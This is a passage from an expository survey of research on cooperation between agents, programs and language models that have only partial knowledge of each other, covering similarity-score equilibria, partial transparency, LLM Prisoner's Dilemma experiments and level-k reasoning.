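Treutlein finds that in a large enough population, it matters how defectors are divided among the types, but their total share is not in itself a problem. In the earlier case of X-agents and Y-agents, if the types are equally common and all X-agents but only a quarter of Y-agents cooperate, then Y-agents are just 20% of the cooperators. X-agents need that share to be at least 25%, so they would lose by cooperating.

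Defectors do more harm when members give only if they expect enough others to give. In the threshold example, suppose a tenth of the class always refuses, while the thresholds of the rest are still spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. The consistent shares of givers become 0, 0.36 and 0.9, so giving spreads only if members initially expect a slightly larger share to give than before. If more than 40% always refuse, the only consistent share is 0. Even members who would give if a fifth of the class did will then refuse, because they can work out that the others will refuse too.

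## Experiments with partial knowledge of a counterpart

A trader will never have its counterpart's full code, and knowing only the counterpart's class may not be enough. Several groups have calculated or measured how much knowledge between these extremes is needed for cooperation. In nearly all of this work, the researchers give the agents that knowledge, so the results are much more informative about how much a trader would need to know than about how it could find out.

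### Programs that receive only a difference score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that can't read each other's code. Before acting, each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. The simplest way to use it is a *threshold policy*, which cooperates if the number is at most some threshold θ and defects otherwise. One of the paper's examples is the giving game with 1 point added to every payoff, so the results for that example apply directly to the giving game.

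In this example, A and B choose thresholds θ_A and θ_B. A then receives

|θ_A − θ_B| + Z,

where Z is a random error spread evenly between 0 and 1. B receives the same difference with an error of its own. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the true difference is 0.25. A gives if its error is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and B gives if its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

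If both thresholds are 1, both agents always give, and neither gains by changing its threshold. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the true difference becomes 0.1, so A gives 80% of the time and B gives 90%. A then earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it earned before. When A gives 20 percentage points less often, B gives 10 points less often, which works like a dependence of 1/2. This is above the 1/3 that the giving game requires. The equilibrium would fail if a gift were worth less than twice what the giver loses by giving it.

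The size of the error makes no difference. If errors ranged from 0 to 10, two thresholds of 10 would work just as well. But any other threshold between zero and the largest error is also an equilibrium if both agents use it. Suppose both thresholds are 0.4, so that each agent gives 40% of the time and earns 0.8. If A raises its threshold to 0.5, the larger difference between the agents cancels the effect of the higher threshold, and A still gives 40% of the time, but B gives only 30% of the time. Neither agent can increase the pair's giving by itself. Two agents that always refuse are also in equilibrium.

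The shape of the error distribution does matter. If it is a bell curve and a gift is worth exactly twice its cost, the agents must share a threshold at or below the middle of the curve, so they give at most half the time. In the giving game, where a gift is worth three times its cost, the same kind of calculation puts the limit at about 95%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could force on it, just as they could if they read each other's code. These outcomes include lopsided ones, in which one player always gives and the other gives less often. But the measure that supports a lopsided outcome can treat two exact copies as more different than two programs that behave differently. If copies always count as at least as similar as any other pair, and the measure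 meets two further conditions, the best equilibrium in games like the giving game gives both players the same payoff. Such a measure can therefore determine how much each player gets, whereas full access to each other's code leaves that open.

All of this depends on the score being accurate. A program that always refuses has a threshold of zero or less, and the score shows how far that threshold is from 1, so a deceiver could not pass for an honest partner in this example.

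### Whether learning finds the cooperative outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing its two actions with a range of mathematical functions. The closer a network's function was to a certain target, the more fully the network cooperated. Each network scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed. Training alternated between the networks, adjusting each to do well against the other's current version.

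In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first trained alone to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training, but they quickly became less cooperative once they trained against each other.

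The networks received the same kind of score in both sets of runs, so a lack of information doesn't explain the failures. Cooperating with similar agents is beneficial only when the other agent does the same. A network that starts at random almost never meets such an agent, so training almost never rewards the policy.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) calculate where learning turns towards cooperation in a simpler model. Each player adjusts one number, θ, to raise its own payoff. A cooperates with probability σ(θ_A + γθ_B) and B with probability σ(θ_B + γθ_A), where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

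Near the midpoint, where both numbers are zero, a small increase in A's number raises A's probability of giving by some amount and B's by γ times that amount. In the giving game, A gains from this if 3γ is greater than 1, so learning that starts near the midpoint moves towards giving when γ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for dependence. The agents can learn this by simply adjusting for selfish gain, without a theory of evidence, but their choices must already be linked. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the strength of the link as well, networks that began with γ at 1.5 reached high payoffs, but networks that began with no link did not reliably find one.

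### A blurred view of the other program

A program that receives a difference score learns only how far its opponent is from itself, not what kind of agent the opponent is. Duclaux and colleagues study *partial transparency*, in which programs have a rough idea of their opponent's identity. Each program receives a belief, a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A *transparency map* determines which belief a program receives when it faces a given opponent. The map can range from always producing the same belief, which gives the program no information about its opponent, to always putting 100% on the true opponent, which is equivalent to letting the program read its opponent's code.

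Each program also has a caution level, α, between 0 and 1. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least α.

The experiments use the payoffs of the giving game and a library of eight programs. The library includes an unconditional giver, an unconditional refuser, DupocBot, CupodBot, and TitForTatBot, which gives to any opponent that gives to an unconditional giver. In one family of transparency maps, a program assigns more probability to opponents that behave like its real opponent, measured by how many of the eight programs the two would treat differently. In another family, it assigns more probability to opponents whose code looks similar to the real opponent's. A temperature setting controls how far the probabilities spread out.

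A calculation from the table of outcomes illustrates this. Suppose DupocBot meets another DupocBot, the map is based on behaviour, and the temperature is 1. DupocBot then assigns probability 0.67 to facing a DupocBot, 0.09 each to TitForTatBot, CupodBot and a program called OBot, and about 0.05 in total to the remaining four. It would give to a DupocBot, TitForTatBot or the unconditional giver. The probabilities of these three total about 0.77, so it gives if its caution is 0.7 and refuses if its caution is 0.8. When it meets the unconditional refuser, the corresponding total is about 0.04, so it refuses at either level.

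Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they listed all equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

Full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual refusal when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At a caution of 0.5, the critical transparency is 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. At a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough. Below the critical level, populations settle on mutual refusal, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling.

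These figures assume that no program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's proof search failed. Logicians have not settled whether such short proofs exist. If they do, populations still reach full cooperation when transparency is high, but there is no longer a single critical level of transparency.

So programs that act on probabilities can cooperate while knowing fairly little about each other, unlike programs that require certainty. But their limited knowledge is reliable, because the true opponent is always one of eight programs that both sides know completely, and the belief never gives any other program a higher probability. A trader that left the true kind of counterpart off its list of candidates could be highly confident and still be wrong.

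### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran a similar test on nine large language models. The models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the other player gets 2. In the prompt, the researchers asked each model to maximize its own points and gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They explained that this referred to how the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also said that the agents were deciding independently and had the same information. Each model made ten decisions at every similarity level from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

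When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) had already found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Most models behaved differently when the prompt included the similarity figure.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
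|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | from never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | from never to always, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then back down to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | never |
| GPT-4o | mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating began to cooperate every time at a stated similarity between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly to keep costs down, so stronger ones may behave differently. They cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

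The models' written reasoning took two main forms. In one, the model treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Told that the similarity was 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued in one response that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that an identical reasoner would notice this too, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way.

Other responses treated the similarity as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. When told the similarity was 40%, Qwen calculated that cooperating would earn 0.8 on average and defecting 1.0. It defected, reasoning that cooperating would earn more only above 50%, which is the threshold for dependence at these stakes. Kundu and colleagues then raised the value of cooperation to the other player to 5 and then to 10, which lowered the threshold to 20% and 10%. At these stakes, three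 of the models cooperated nearly every time once the similarity reached 10–30%.

A similarity percentage can still mean different things, because it doesn't specify what a 70% similar agent does the other 30% of the time. Most responses of the second kind assumed that it would decide independently and defect. In that case the dependence is 0.7 and cooperating is worthwhile. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what the first agent does. The dependence is then only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and cooperating is worthwhile only if the similarity is above 75%. Two agents could therefore agree on the score and the payoffs, both reason evidentially, and still choose differently.

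The wording of the prompt and the number of players also affected the results. When the prompt stated how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. In a three-player game, the calculated threshold for cooperation is again 50%, but neither DeepSeek nor Gemma cooperated more than 42% of the time at any level of similarity. This result is discouraging for proposals such as evidential cooperation in large worlds, which rely on agents reasoning this way about vast numbers of partners.

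### Where the score comes from

The experiment gives models a similarity score, so it tests how they use someone else's estimate of their dependence on the other agent. It does not test whether they could judge that resemblance and estimate the dependence themselves, which is most of what an acausal trader has to do.

Whether the score was meaningful had little effect on some models' choices. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. In another test, the prompt described the score as a comparison of either the agents' results on a particular set of questions or two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random sequences as irrelevant, but they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the sequences matched completely.

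Kundu and colleagues also had each model read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own, and estimate how similar the two models were. The estimates were high even when the answers had little in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that similarity scores based on agreement led to almost universal defection. The average payoff was 1.02, on a scale where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. With scores based on the models' own estimates, it rose to 1.62. The models cooperated more either because they overestimated their similarity or because they saw a similarity in reasoning that the answers didn't reveal, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

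Two other studies come closer to what a trader would have to do. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. So their cooperation depended on the correlation between choices, and being the same model mattered only as a sign of that correlation.

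*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents can infer for themselves how similar they are and settle into stable cooperation. The paper explains this with the embedded agents described earlier, which treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices. But according to Kundu and colleagues, the language-model agents saw records of either their past games with each other or how each had played against the same third parties. An acausal trader has no such record of its counterpart.

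### How many steps ahead people think

A trader might also know how many steps ahead its counterpart thinks. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning with a guessing game called a *beauty contest*. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, names 33. One who expects the others to name 33 names 22, and one who expects 22 names 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

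*Level-k* models classify players by how far they follow this chain. A level-0 player uses some simple rule, such as guessing at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many guesses were close to 33 or 22, which suggests that people usually think one or two steps ahead.

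In a *cognitive hierarchy*, each player instead expects a mixture of all the levels below its own. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed this model in 2004 and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits behaviour in many games. With that average, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player expects two level-0 players for every three at level 1, so it predicts an average guess of 40 and names 27.

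Both models end the regress with a fixed rule at the lowest level, as a depth-limited simulation does. Thinking more steps ahead wouldn't help people trade in the giving game, because refusing is the best response to anything the other player does, so every level from 1 upwards refuses. In both models, each player also assumes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than it does, so it never considers an equal whose choice might match its own and never finds any dependence between their choices.

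Language models can follow such chains further than most people do. Kundu and colleagues included a game in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller takes business from the other. The best response to 5 is 4, to 4 is 3, and to 3 is 2. GPT-5.4 mini chose 2 between 50% and 70% of the time, which takes three steps if it started from 5. It may also have recognised the game, whose equilibrium is in many textbooks.

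Thinking longer didn't make the models less willing to cooperate with similar agents. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the highest level, it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating as similarity rose past about 50%, consistent with the calculation. At low effort, the switch was more gradual.

### When deeper models paid off

In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee tested whether modeling other agents more deeply is worth the effort. They simulated a market based on a digital library at the University of Michigan, in which software agents buy and sell services such as web searches. A buyer asks for bids, chooses a seller, pays, and only then learns how good the service is. Every agent sees all the bids and which one the buyer accepts.

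The agents differ in what they know about each other:

- A 0-level agent has no model of anyone. It learns by trial and error which prices or purchases have paid off.
- A 1-level agent learns from observation what each of the others tends to do, and already knows how best to respond.
- A 2-level agent also knows how the others respond to what they expect, and learns what they expect from each other.

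Vidal and Durfee found that agents with deeper models usually did better, leaving aside the computation those models required. The advantage ranged from large to barely noticeable, and in some markets an agent did better by ignoring its deeper model, because the model was inaccurate or added nothing useful. The amount of price fluctuation helped predict the benefit.

These agents had advantages that an acausal trader lacks. They could correct their models after every sale, and their designers had built in the knowledge of how others respond. An agent in the market could also drop a poor model of what its counterpart expects, but an acausal trader can't. Without such a model, A can't estimate whether B's choice depends on what B expects A to do, which is the kind of knowledge that separates a 2-level agent from a 1-level one.
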